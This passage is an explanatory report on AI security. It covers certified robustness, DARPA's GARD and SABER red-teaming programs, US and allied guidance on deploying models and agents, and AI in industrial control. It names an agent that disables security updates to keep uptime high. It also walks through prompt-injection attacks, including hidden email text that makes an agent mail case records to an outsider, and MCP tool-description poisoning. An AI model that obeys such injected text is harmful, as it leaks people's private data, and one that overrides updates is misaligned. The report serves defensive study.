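Say the hour contains 60 chlorine readings, $\sigma$ is 0.1 milligrams per liter (mg/L), and the detector answers "faulty" for 9,810 of 10,000 noisy copies. After allowing for sampling error, the vendor can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least about 0.976. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.976)\approx 1.98$,

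$$R \approx 0.1 \times 1.98 \approx 0.2 \text{ mg/L}$$

The proof works because a small change to the readings moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible model consistent with $p_A$. Even for that model, the share of "faulty" answers can't fall below

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)$$

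For a change of 0.1 mg/L, at least 84% of the copies still produce "faulty". For a change of 0.2 mg/L, the minimum is about half, so the majority result could change.

An attacker could use this allowance to move one reading by just under 0.2 mg/L, or to move all 60 by about 0.026 mg/L each. Neither would change the answer. But replacing the whole hour with readings recorded on a good day is a much larger change, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The vendor can't fix this with a better proof, because Cohen and colleagues also showed that $R$ is the largest radius anyone can guarantee from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

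The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same. If the detector wrongly calls the original readings "sound", smoothing may guarantee the same mistake for all nearby readings.

More noise can extend the radius, but it also hides details the model needs. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly with a guarantee that covers at least the stated radius.

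| Guaranteed radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 levels each. A sticker on a road sign would usually change many pixels by much more. These accuracies are from 2019, and newer models may do better, but the proof still covers only changes within the radius.

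Computing time is another obstacle. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each photograph, which took 110 seconds. Without a certificate, an answer took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the model declined to answer 12% of the time, and an attacker can make it more likely to decline. The plant could treat each refusal as a warning and send a technician, but an attacker could then waste the technician's time.

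### GARD, 2019 to 2024

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to find defenses that would work more broadly through its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). In announcing the program, DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a person would easily recognize but a self-driving car's model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing defenses worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures that might have little to do with security. GARD sought defenses against broad categories of attack and planned to test them in realistic scenarios. Its researchers released a software library of attacks and defenses, images for research on physical patches, practice defenses for people learning to evaluate them, and a testbed called Armory. DARPA (2021) said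 users could change Armory's scenarios to check whether a defense still worked across a range of attacks.

Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* shows why testing against a range of attacks matters. On 100 test images, one patch attack succeeded 99% of the time, both with and without a defense. Another succeeded 56% of the time without the defense and 61% with it. A developer who tried only the weaker attack would have greatly overestimated the undefended model's robustness. The defense was a baseline for comparison, so its failure doesn't show how well GARD's best defenses worked.

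GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and its last budget request was $10 million. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran it, said that the program had built state-of-the-art defenses and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The article gives no test results for the defenses. GARD's public tools are easier to judge, and they address the problem of weak tests. Nasr and colleagues later found that language model developers were still relying on such tests.

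### SABER and tests in the field

A model can also behave differently outside the laboratory. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes tests with a printed patch and 540 frames shot on a phone. Defenses scored 30–50% lower at some viewing angles than at others, and did better in brighter light. Most defenses that had worked on digital images also worked on the printed patch, but one that had done well on digital images fell behind many others because it tended to mistake people for patches.

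DARPA's current program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), takes such tests much further. In its launch announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the agency said that most demonstrated attacks came from laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Such attacks might not work as well in a military operation. DARPA's program page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

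*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a plan to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and use it against AI systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. The 24-month schedule includes two nine-month exercises, the first against a self-driving ground vehicle and the second against a drone. Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

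Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages DARPA's SABER program, told SIGNAL Media that people had focused too much on the model and not enough on everything around it. Its article *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* also lists the sensors, data links and surroundings as targets. The red team can combine physical objects, hacking and electronic warfare, but only to disrupt the AI. For example, it might break into a sensor to corrupt the images the model receives. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will work with different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none.

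The harms are concrete. Attackers try to reduce the vehicle's average speed and make the drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. Bastian proposed scoring the red team's effectiveness as

$$R_{\text{team}} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of creating the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 miles per hour to 10, so that $P=0.5$. If $T$ and $C$ are also 0.5, the score is 2. The target is a 20% improvement over the first experiment by the third, and the program hopes for 40% by the fourth.

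This score is higher for cheaper, faster attacks, which is reasonable because an enemy also has a budget. But it can also rise when attacks become cheaper without doing any more damage, so a reader would need to see $P$ separately. For the drone, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack, and putting that into $P$ would give a more destructive team a lower score. Using the mission success rate under attack instead would avoid this.

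SABER covers models that classify what sensors detect, not language models. It assesses weaknesses without trying to fix them, though the red team will share what it learns. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Neither announcement includes test results. Much of the work is classified Secret, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so outsiders may never see the most useful findings.

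### What a tester can certify

The White House's phrase "robust, and resilient" names two properties, and testers can certify only part of either. A single successful attack proves that a model isn't robust against that attack. Testers can certify that a model is robust only within stated limits, such as a radius of 0.2 mg/L around certain readings or a failure rate below 1% for one kind of email. Whether real attackers will stay within those limits is a judgment about the attackers, and more trials of the same kind won't settle it.

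A buyer can better judge a model's resistance to attack by asking how hard the testers tried to break it. Two days of automated tests by the vendor's own staff are much weaker evidence than a month of work by outsiders who had the model's weights and knew every defense. The vendor should also report the attacks that succeeded during development. If it found none, its tests were probably too weak.

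Resilience is easier to test in some ways, because the tester doesn't have to find a way to fool the model. At the water plant, the tester can replace the detector's output with "sound" while a chlorine sensor is failing, and see whether a separate alarm or a routine water sample catches the problem before the dose becomes unsafe. If either does, the result holds for any attack that works only by suppressing the detector's warning, including attacks not yet invented. The result doesn't cover an attacker who also disables the alarm, and someone still has to judge how likely that is.

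## Deploying models and agents on an organization's network

Testing shows the water plant how its email assistant handles malicious input. Once the assistant is connected to the plant's network, attackers can also target the server, the staff accounts and everything the assistant can reach. The main US guidance on deployment is NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), an 11-page sheet. NSA's AI Security Center wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NSA released it on April 15, 2024, to support defense contractors and owners of national security systems.

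The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that take a model someone else built and run it on their own servers or in a private cloud, as the plant does with its downloaded language model. The guidance excludes organizations that only use a system someone else has deployed, such as a chatbot on a vendor's servers.

### The 2024 procedure

The plant first has to decide who is responsible for the AI system's security. The agencies want it to be the person accountable for the organization's cybersecurity. Otherwise the maintenance department might set up the assistant on its own, and nobody in IT would know that it needs patching. The agencies also tell operators to get a threat model (an account of the likely attacks and weak points) from the developer and to write down which risks they accept. A plant that downloads a free model has no contract that lets it demand a threat model.

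Next, the plant should harden the environment by running the model in a sandbox, an isolated part of the server, behind a firewall that allows only listed connections. The assistant needs to reach the mail server and the work-order system, but not the pump controllers. The agencies reason that operators should assume an intruder will get in or already has. If a malicious model file gets past the plant's checks, the firewall limits what it can do. The agencies also want operators to have a way to cut all incoming connections to the model at once in a major incident.

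The plant then restricts access to the model's interface, through which people and programs send requests to the model. It requires users to log in and encrypts connections. Administrators need a dedicated workstation and a login method that resists phishing. The interface should return only the data a task requires, because extra detail helps attackers reconstruct training data. The fault detector, for example, could return only "faulty" or "sound", because the exact score would help an attacker search for an adversarial example.

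NSA and its partners also recommend validating and sanitizing all input, partly to reduce prompt injection. This works well for ordinary software, where a programmer can define a valid date or account number and reject everything else. Nobody can write such a rule for email, because a message like "Please cancel Thursday's inspection" could be a supplier's legitimate request or an attack.

### Protecting the weights

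The agencies single out the model's weights as particularly critical. A thief who copies them gets the product of expensive computing, data and research for almost nothing, and can practice attacks on the copy in private.

The agencies recommend requiring two authorized people for access to the weights, so that one stolen account or dishonest employee isn't enough to get in. They also recommend that operators encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, so that a stolen disk can't be decrypted without it. Operators should keep the weights in a separate, highly restricted part of the network. Where feasible, they should also disable communication hardware they don't need and guard against side channels, such as signals that equipment gives off while it runs.

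Encrypting stored weights doesn't fully protect them, because the server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the running server may be able to copy them from memory. A cap on outgoing traffic would slow the theft, although the agencies don't mention one. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, copying it out would take about 31 hours, which gives staff some time to notice.

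How much of this is worth doing depends on the model. Anyone can download the plant's language model, so keeping the original weights secret would be pointless, but the plant still has to prevent changes to its copy. If the plant trains the model further on its own emails, the new weights need more protection. The defense contractor that trained a model on controlled drawings has good reason to use every barrier on the list.

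### Logging, patching and retesting

The operator should log the model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and set up automatic alerts. A burst of nearly identical inputs may mean someone is searching for one that fools the model. Intruders often try to erase their tracks, so the agencies recommend backing up the logs to storage where nobody can alter the entries. Because the logs will contain the text of the plant's emails, they are worth stealing. The agencies therefore list logs, along with weights and outputs, among the data to encrypt.

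The plant should install security fixes for its ordinary software promptly, but it should fully evaluate a new version of the model first, since an update can change how the model behaves. It should also keep the last approved copy ready. The agencies recommend hiring outside experts to try to break into systems that are about to go live, who may find weaknesses the staff overlooked.

Most of this advice still holds, because it is ordinary network security applied to a new kind of software. But the agencies' 2024 text mentions prompt injection only once, as an example of input to sanitize, and does not discuss agents. Its access controls deal mostly with who can reach the model. With an agent, it also matters what the model can access and on whose authority. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA addressed agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take.

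### The 2026 guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA and the NSA were the US co-authors, alongside agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NSA (2026) announced its release on April 30, 2026, and CISA (2026) did so the next morning. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), dated July 21, is a later edition with small changes in wording, such as telling organizations to adopt agents "cautiously" instead of "with security in mind".

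The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at startup, or leaves agents poorly separated | An attacker who controls a scheduling add-on gets into customer accounts, then into billing and refunds |
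| Behavior | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or attackers manipulate it | An agent told to maximize uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread through connected agents and tools | Agents accept another agent's made-up output as true, and one of them selects a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one erred |

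The main advice is to give each agent only the access its task requires, which is known as the principle of least privilege. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organizations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organization should start with a small, well-defined job and expand the agent's access only as its record justifies. The organization should also consider whether it needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

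Several of the detailed practices apply least privilege. Each agent gets its own identity instead of borrowing an employee's, with credentials that expire when the job ends. It can't change its own permissions or write to the logs. A person must approve actions that could do serious harm if they were wrong, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network, and the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker who had fooled it could also persuade it that no approval was needed.

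The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices and doesn't rank them, which makes it harder to use for a small utility with one IT employee. It also doesn't define "low-risk". An agent in a plant's control room would clearly not qualify, but an agent that answers routine email is harder to classify, because its risk depends on what else it can do. The agencies note that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defense and infrastructure, so some organizations have presumably gone beyond the advice already.

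### How agents connect to their tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, seven months after the deployment sheet. A program on the agent's side passes the model's request to an MCP server, which runs the tool and returns the result. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a sheet released on May 20, calls MCP the de facto standard and warns that its adoption has outpaced its security. The protocol makes authorization optional, and many implementations don't check who is making a request.

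Two cases show how permissions given to tools and agents can expose private data. Users of a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave it blanket access to act for them. A malicious or compromised tool could then read their private projects and publish the contents in public ones. In the other case, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a malicious server, which supplied a tool description that manipulated the agent into exposing the user's messages. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use, so even a careful check at installation would have missed it.

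NSA recommends giving each tool its own sandbox, treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, and logging each call with its exact parameters. It also recommends an outgoing proxy, a gateway that lets the agent contact only approved outside addresses. The proxy applies its rules regardless of what the model has read, so an attacker can't change them by feeding the model malicious text.

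### One malicious email

Suppose a benefits agency has an agent handle its public inbox and gives it permission to read incoming email, query the case database and send messages. Typically, someone emails to ask why a payment is late, and the agent looks up the case and replies.

An attacker sends a similar question. Below it, in white text on a white background, the attacker adds a request, supposedly from the agency's auditors, for the assistant to find every case opened this month and email the list to an outside address. The agent reads the whole message, and the model treats the hidden text as an instruction. Because the agent is authorized both to see the records and to send them, it retrieves them from the database and emails the list.

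The 2024 access controls would not stop this attack, because the attacker never logs in, the agent uses its own valid account, and all the connections are encrypted. The log shows an authorized agent making a query and sending a message, which is most of its normal work. ASD's ACSC and its partners call this pattern a "confused deputy", because the attacker uses the authority of a trusted agent to do something the attacker could not do directly.

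The theft needs all three permissions, so removing any one of them prevents it. The agent needs incoming email and the database to answer questions about late payments, so the agency should remove the permission to send. The agent can write a draft, and an employee can check the recipient and the text before sending it. The agency also has to block other ways of sending data out. For example, if the agent can open web pages, the attacker can have it request a page on the attacker's own site with the stolen data in the address.

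The agency should also narrow the database permission. Ordinary code, not the model, can limit each query to the verified sender's case. If an employee then approves a bad draft, the agency exposes at most one person's record instead of a month of records.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves when removing an agent's permissions is enough to protect it from prompt injection. The proof compares the agent with a hypothetical twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the twin would not also reveal. Under the proof's assumptions, an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, it has permanently lost every tool an injected instruction could call. Revoking the tools later gives injected instructions time to use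 them.

The proof applies to agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted, and it assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single action. It covers leaks but not other harm, such as deleting a case. It also doesn't show whether the agent is still useful. An agent that can do nothing passes, so the agency has to measure separately how much work gets done.

Dongol also shows why the employee should approve the exact message and not just the act of sending. Suppose the employee reads a draft and clicks "allow one email". An injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data first, and the system then blocks the real reply because the approval has already been used. If the approval covers only one exact message, the system blocks any other message. An attacker who can time the agent's messages precisely might still learn whether the private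 data matched the approved text, but this would reveal much less.

Approving 300 drafts a day at a minute each takes five hours, and a tired employee may stop reading them properly. The agency could let the agent send a few standard replies without review if ordinary code fills in the case status and sends the reply only to the address on file. The model would only choose which standard reply to send, so the worst an attacker could do with this permission is trigger the wrong one.

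### Why a 1% success rate is too high

The agency might instead leave the permissions alone and install a filter that looks for malicious instructions. Suppose the filter and the model's own training together stop 99% of attacks. If the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the same calculation as for the vendor's test emails gives the chance that at least one succeeds:

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

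A filter ten times better, which lets through 0.1%, cuts the attacker's chance of success to about 10%. But the attacker can raise it back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails, which cost almost nothing. In general, an attacker has about a 63% chance of success after $1/p$ attempts, where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt.

The attempts won't be fully independent, since similar emails tend to fail together, but language models are somewhat random, so the same attack can fail once and work later. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) attacked a defended programming agent on 232 tasks and succeeded on 11. When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, all 55 attacks failed. If every rerun had the original 4.7% chance of success, all 55 would fail about 7% of the time, so the result is consistent with luck playing a large part.

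CISA's November 30 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to carry out intrusions. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. According to CISA, the agents use familiar techniques but work faster and on more targets. The same automation could write and send 1,000 different prompt-injection emails, though the alert concerns network intrusions and not prompt injection in particular.

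Limits on permissions don't weaken with repeated attempts. If the agent can't send email, every injected instruction to email the records will fail. The agency still has to enforce the limit outside the model, because the model may not follow a rule written into its prompt. Filters remain useful as a second layer, partly because each blocked email can alert staff to an attack. An attacker with a 1% success rate will fail 99 times on average before succeeding, so staff who act on the alerts may be able to stop the attack in time.

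### Separating instructions from content

Developers can also counter prompt injection by training the model to tell instructions from information. *SecPO* (2026) describes putting untrusted data in its own type of message and training the model on simulated attacks until it follows only the trusted part. According to a review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), training models to rank instructions, marking untrusted text and detecting attacks all lower the risk without solving the problem. A model that receives both instructions and information may still confuse them.

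Some systems instead check each action against the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one of these, Task Shield, let 2.07% of attacks succeed while completing 69.79% of tasks on a standard test. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

A stricter approach uses two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model chooses the actions without ever seeing that text. CaMeL is the best-known version. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any untrusted text. At the benefits agency, the program might extract the case number from the email, look up the case, write a reply and save it as a draft. The quarantined model extracts the number, and separate software runs the program, tracks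 where each piece of data came from and checks each action against the agency's rules. The hidden note can't add a step because the privileged model has already written the program.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the program was fixed too early. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent could follow only the paths in its program, so it couldn't add a step when a result showed that one was needed.

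CaMeL adds less to a current model than the average suggests. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, an older model, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because the set of attacks was fixed, and stronger, adaptive attacks have beaten every leading model tested in a large public competition. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that use fixed attacks. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection against added steps comes from its design, so it doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried.

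That protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a coordinating agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the contents as untrusted. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Each agent was running CaMeL correctly. The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted data between agents through a separate channel, which reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

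The Twin Agent design gives up some of this strictness to keep the agent useful. One agent reads the untrusted material and sends the other, which can act, a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters. A detector checks each hint. Hu and colleagues are betting that an attack on a strong model needs more text than that. They compared it with other designs on two sets of tasks:

| Tasks and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
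|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | No defense | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Office, travel and banking tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defense | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

CaMeL's score somewhat understates its performance, because the researchers allowed it fewer retries than usual to save computing. Its developers reported about 35% with the normal number. Twin Agent did worse on some work than its average suggests, completing 66.7% of tasks in a workplace messaging program, down from 90.5% with no defense. On the bug-fixing tasks, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as an undefended agent.

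The attacks in the table were fixed in advance. The 11 successes in 232 tasks (4.7%) came from a later test in which the attackers knew how Twin Agent worked, and the design comes with no proof that a better attack wouldn't succeed more often. For an agency facing thousands of emails, a 4.7% success rate is far too high to justify giving the agent free use of the database and the outbox, though it may be acceptable for an agent that can only write drafts.

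CaMeL's stronger guarantee depends on somebody writing the right rules. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem for several designs that enforce security outside the model. An attacker who can't add a step to the agency's program can still make the quarantined model return someone else's case number. The program would then follow its planned steps in order, but look up the wrong person and put their details in the reply. To prevent this, the agency needs a rule that the case must belong to the sender. The tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues used no such rules, so they don't show how well an agency would write the rules or how many more legitimate tasks the rules would block.

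## Adding AI to industrial control systems

Attackers who fool the benefits agency's email agent can steal records, but fooling the water plant's fault detector may lead an operator to add the wrong dose of chlorine to a city's water. The detector works with operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines.

### How a plant differs from an office

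A failure in operational technology (OT) can injure people or destroy equipment. Damon Small of the security company Xcape told ClearanceJobs that even a subtle AI malfunction could cause an outage or endanger the public, so OT needs a much higher standard of assurance than office computing.

OT equipment also lasts much longer than IT equipment. A plant might replace its laptops every five years but keep a pump controller for 25. The controller may be too weak to run encryption, may store its readings in a format nobody else uses, and may come from a company that no longer issues security fixes.

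Timing also matters more in industrial control systems than in office systems. A controller may have to respond within a fraction of a second, while a language model on a distant server can take several seconds. Office workers can usually wait for a computer to restart, but restarting a dosing controller may interrupt treatment, so operators often save updates for planned shutdowns. This complicates the standard advice to install fixes promptly and disconnect compromised systems. Disconnecting a system is usually safe in an office but could cause an accident in a plant.

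### The 2024 DHS documents and the 2025 principles

CISA and ASD's ACSC published the main guidance for this setting, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on December 3, 2025, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. The guidance is voluntary. In *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* (Robb, 2026), Floris Dankaart of the security consultancy NCC Group says that most earlier AI guidance addressed office systems instead of operational technology.

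The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published two broader documents in 2024. In April it issued safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners, in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, SC Media reported. They covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design or use. Those failures include poor maintenance and too much or too little reliance on AI, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. DHS organized its advice around the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which are govern, map, measure and manage. It also told owners to find out where they depended on AI vendors and to agree with those vendors on who would handle which protections, according to Duo.

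In November 2024, DHS and its AI Safety and Security Board released a voluntary framework of roles and responsibilities. It covers cloud providers and AI developers as well as infrastructure owners (Akin, *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). Morrison Foerster (2025) considered it more targeted and practical than earlier federal frameworks.

It is unclear whether either document still represents DHS policy. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That month DHS also ended all memberships on several advisory committees, possibly including the AI board, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. In September 2025, CISA's *Partner AI Publications* page still listed the November framework, but it also listed Biden's revoked order, so the page may just have been out of date. The 2025 principles don't list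 either DHS document as a resource. Since both documents were voluntary, a utility can still use them as background, but the 2025 principles are a better starting point.

### The Purdue model

The agencies use the Purdue model, which engineers adopted in the 1990s, to show where AI fits in a plant. It sorts equipment into levels, from the sensors up to the business offices:

| Level | What it contains | AI uses the agencies list | At the water plant |
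|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models | Chlorine sensors |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help maintain a safe state | Dosing pump controller |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory software for one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble | Screen that shows the fault detector's warnings |
| 3 | Site-wide records and operations | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators | Archive of readings and the detector's server |
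| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models, agents and analysis of exported data | Email assistant |

Traffic between levels should pass through controlled points, usually with a buffer network between levels 3 and 4. An intruder who gets in through the email assistant must then cross several barriers before reaching a pump. CISA and ASD's ACSC say predictive models like the detector typically belong at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5.

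Some new OT devices have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A level 1 controller that depends on its vendor's cloud creates a path from the internet to the pump it controls, bypassing the barriers at higher levels of the network.

A model's level doesn't fully determine its risk, either. The email assistant is at level 4 and can't operate a valve, but if it drafts a work order canceling a sensor calibration and a busy manager approves it, the mistake can still affect the dose.

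### Deciding whether the plant needs a model

The agencies' four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology, govern it, and build in oversight and failsafes. To follow the first principle, staff need to learn how a model can fail and how to check its output. The agencies suggest training them to check the output against other sensors or their own senses. For example, a technician might listen to a pump that the model has classified as healthy.

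Before adding AI, a utility should ask whether an established tool would do the job. A simple rule can flag any chlorine reading that hasn't changed for an hour. The rule costs almost nothing, anyone can inspect it, and it has no training data to poison. The utility needs a learned model only for faults that such rules miss, such as a sensor that slowly drifts out of calibration. NSA (2025) advised using AI in operational technology only where its benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

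The agencies illustrate the decision with a fictional organization that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. Before buying a tool, it sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limits data collection to 80% of network bandwidth. Having these targets makes it easier to drop a tool that doesn't work. The organization should also have set a numerical limit on false alarms, which it requires only to be "rare".

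The plant also has to check that its data are good enough. Water Online's *We Bought The AI Tool Too Early* describes a utility that bought an AI tool before its data infrastructure was ready.

### The contract and the data

Suppose the plant decides to buy the detector. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend negotiating these points with the vendor:

- What the AI features do, how they are built into the product, and where the models run, including a software bill of materials.
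- Notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- Whether the vendor may train on the plant's data, where the data will be stored, and how the vendor will encrypt them.
- Whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud.
- The conditions for turning AI features on or off, with the operator in control.

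The ability to turn AI off may matter most to a small plant, because vendors can add AI to equipment the plant already owns. In *AI Guardrails #1*, from a series of position papers for water utilities, the engineering consultant Andy Bochman warns that the choice may become whether to use AI "knowingly or unknowingly".

The plant should be most careful with engineering data such as network diagrams and control logic, which stay accurate for years and can help an attacker plan damage. Sensor readings lose their value sooner, but the agencies warn that a model trained on them may retain their patterns for much longer. Someone who steals the detector's weights might learn when the plant refills its reservoirs.

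The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system rather than give the system standing access to the plant's network. A server at level 3 could send readings through a one-way device that physically cannot carry traffic back. If attackers took over the vendor's cloud, they would have the readings but no connection to the controllers. They could still send false advice to an operator's screen by another route, and one-way transfer would not protect the equipment if the operator acted on it.

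### Testing and launch

Governing AI begins with deciding who is responsible for it. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* describes a workshop where one participant compared AI risk to a "hot potato" that executives pass around. CISA and its partners want senior leaders, OT and IT experts, and security staff to be involved, with written roles that also cover the vendor. At a small plant, one person may fill most of these roles.

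The agencies recommend testing a model on separate equipment before connecting it to live systems. The vendor could replay old readings through the detector, then connect it to a spare controller. Next, the plant could run the detector on live data for three months without showing operators its warnings. A technician would compare the warnings with the faults staff found by other means. Three months might include only 25 real faults, too few to measure the detection rate precisely, but it would be long enough to expose a serious false alarm problem.

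The plant also needs a threshold for turning the detector off. For example, if the detector misses more than two of the last 20 confirmed faults, operators could go back to simple rules and manual checks. The agencies recommend such thresholds but leave the numbers to operators. They acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office systems and that AI may not meet the strict safety certifications some plants require.

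### Language models, human review and manual fallback

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A language model can make up a plausible answer, may answer the same question differently each time, and can't reliably show why it chose an answer. A plant could use one to summarize a maintenance manual, but it shouldn't use one to decide whether a chlorine level is safe.

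The agencies want a person involved whenever AI directly controls equipment. In *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* (Sivesind, 2025), April Lenhard of the security company Qualys described AI's intended role as "an extra set of eyes and not ... an unsupervised pair of hands". The detector fits this description because it can warn an operator but can't change the dose.

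Human review works only if the reviewer has time, independent information and the skill to disagree. CISA and its partners warn that problems in a system under active AI control can escalate before operators notice them, and that people who rely on a model may lose the skills they need when it fails. An operator who hasn't questioned the detector in a year is a weak safeguard, so the plant could ask staff to record their own judgment of a few readings before they see the detector's output.

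The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Many organizations may be unable to sustain manual operation for long. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cited a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). A plant can find its own limit by running a shift without the detector, and later one without its automated controls, when there is no emergency.

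Bochman describes a hypothetical attack in which attackers corrupt an AI system's recommendations for months, while operators slowly lose the habit of thinking for themselves. The attackers then cut power to some pumps and make the AI's advice worse at the same time, so the operators cannot work out what has failed. Bochman cites no reported case of such an attack. Regular practice without the AI would make it much less effective.

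### Detecting drift

Data drift can make the detector less accurate even if nobody attacks it, for example when the plant switches to a different river, replaces its sensors or changes its treatment process. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging inputs and outputs, setting safe operating limits and watching for drift, but they don't prescribe a statistical test.

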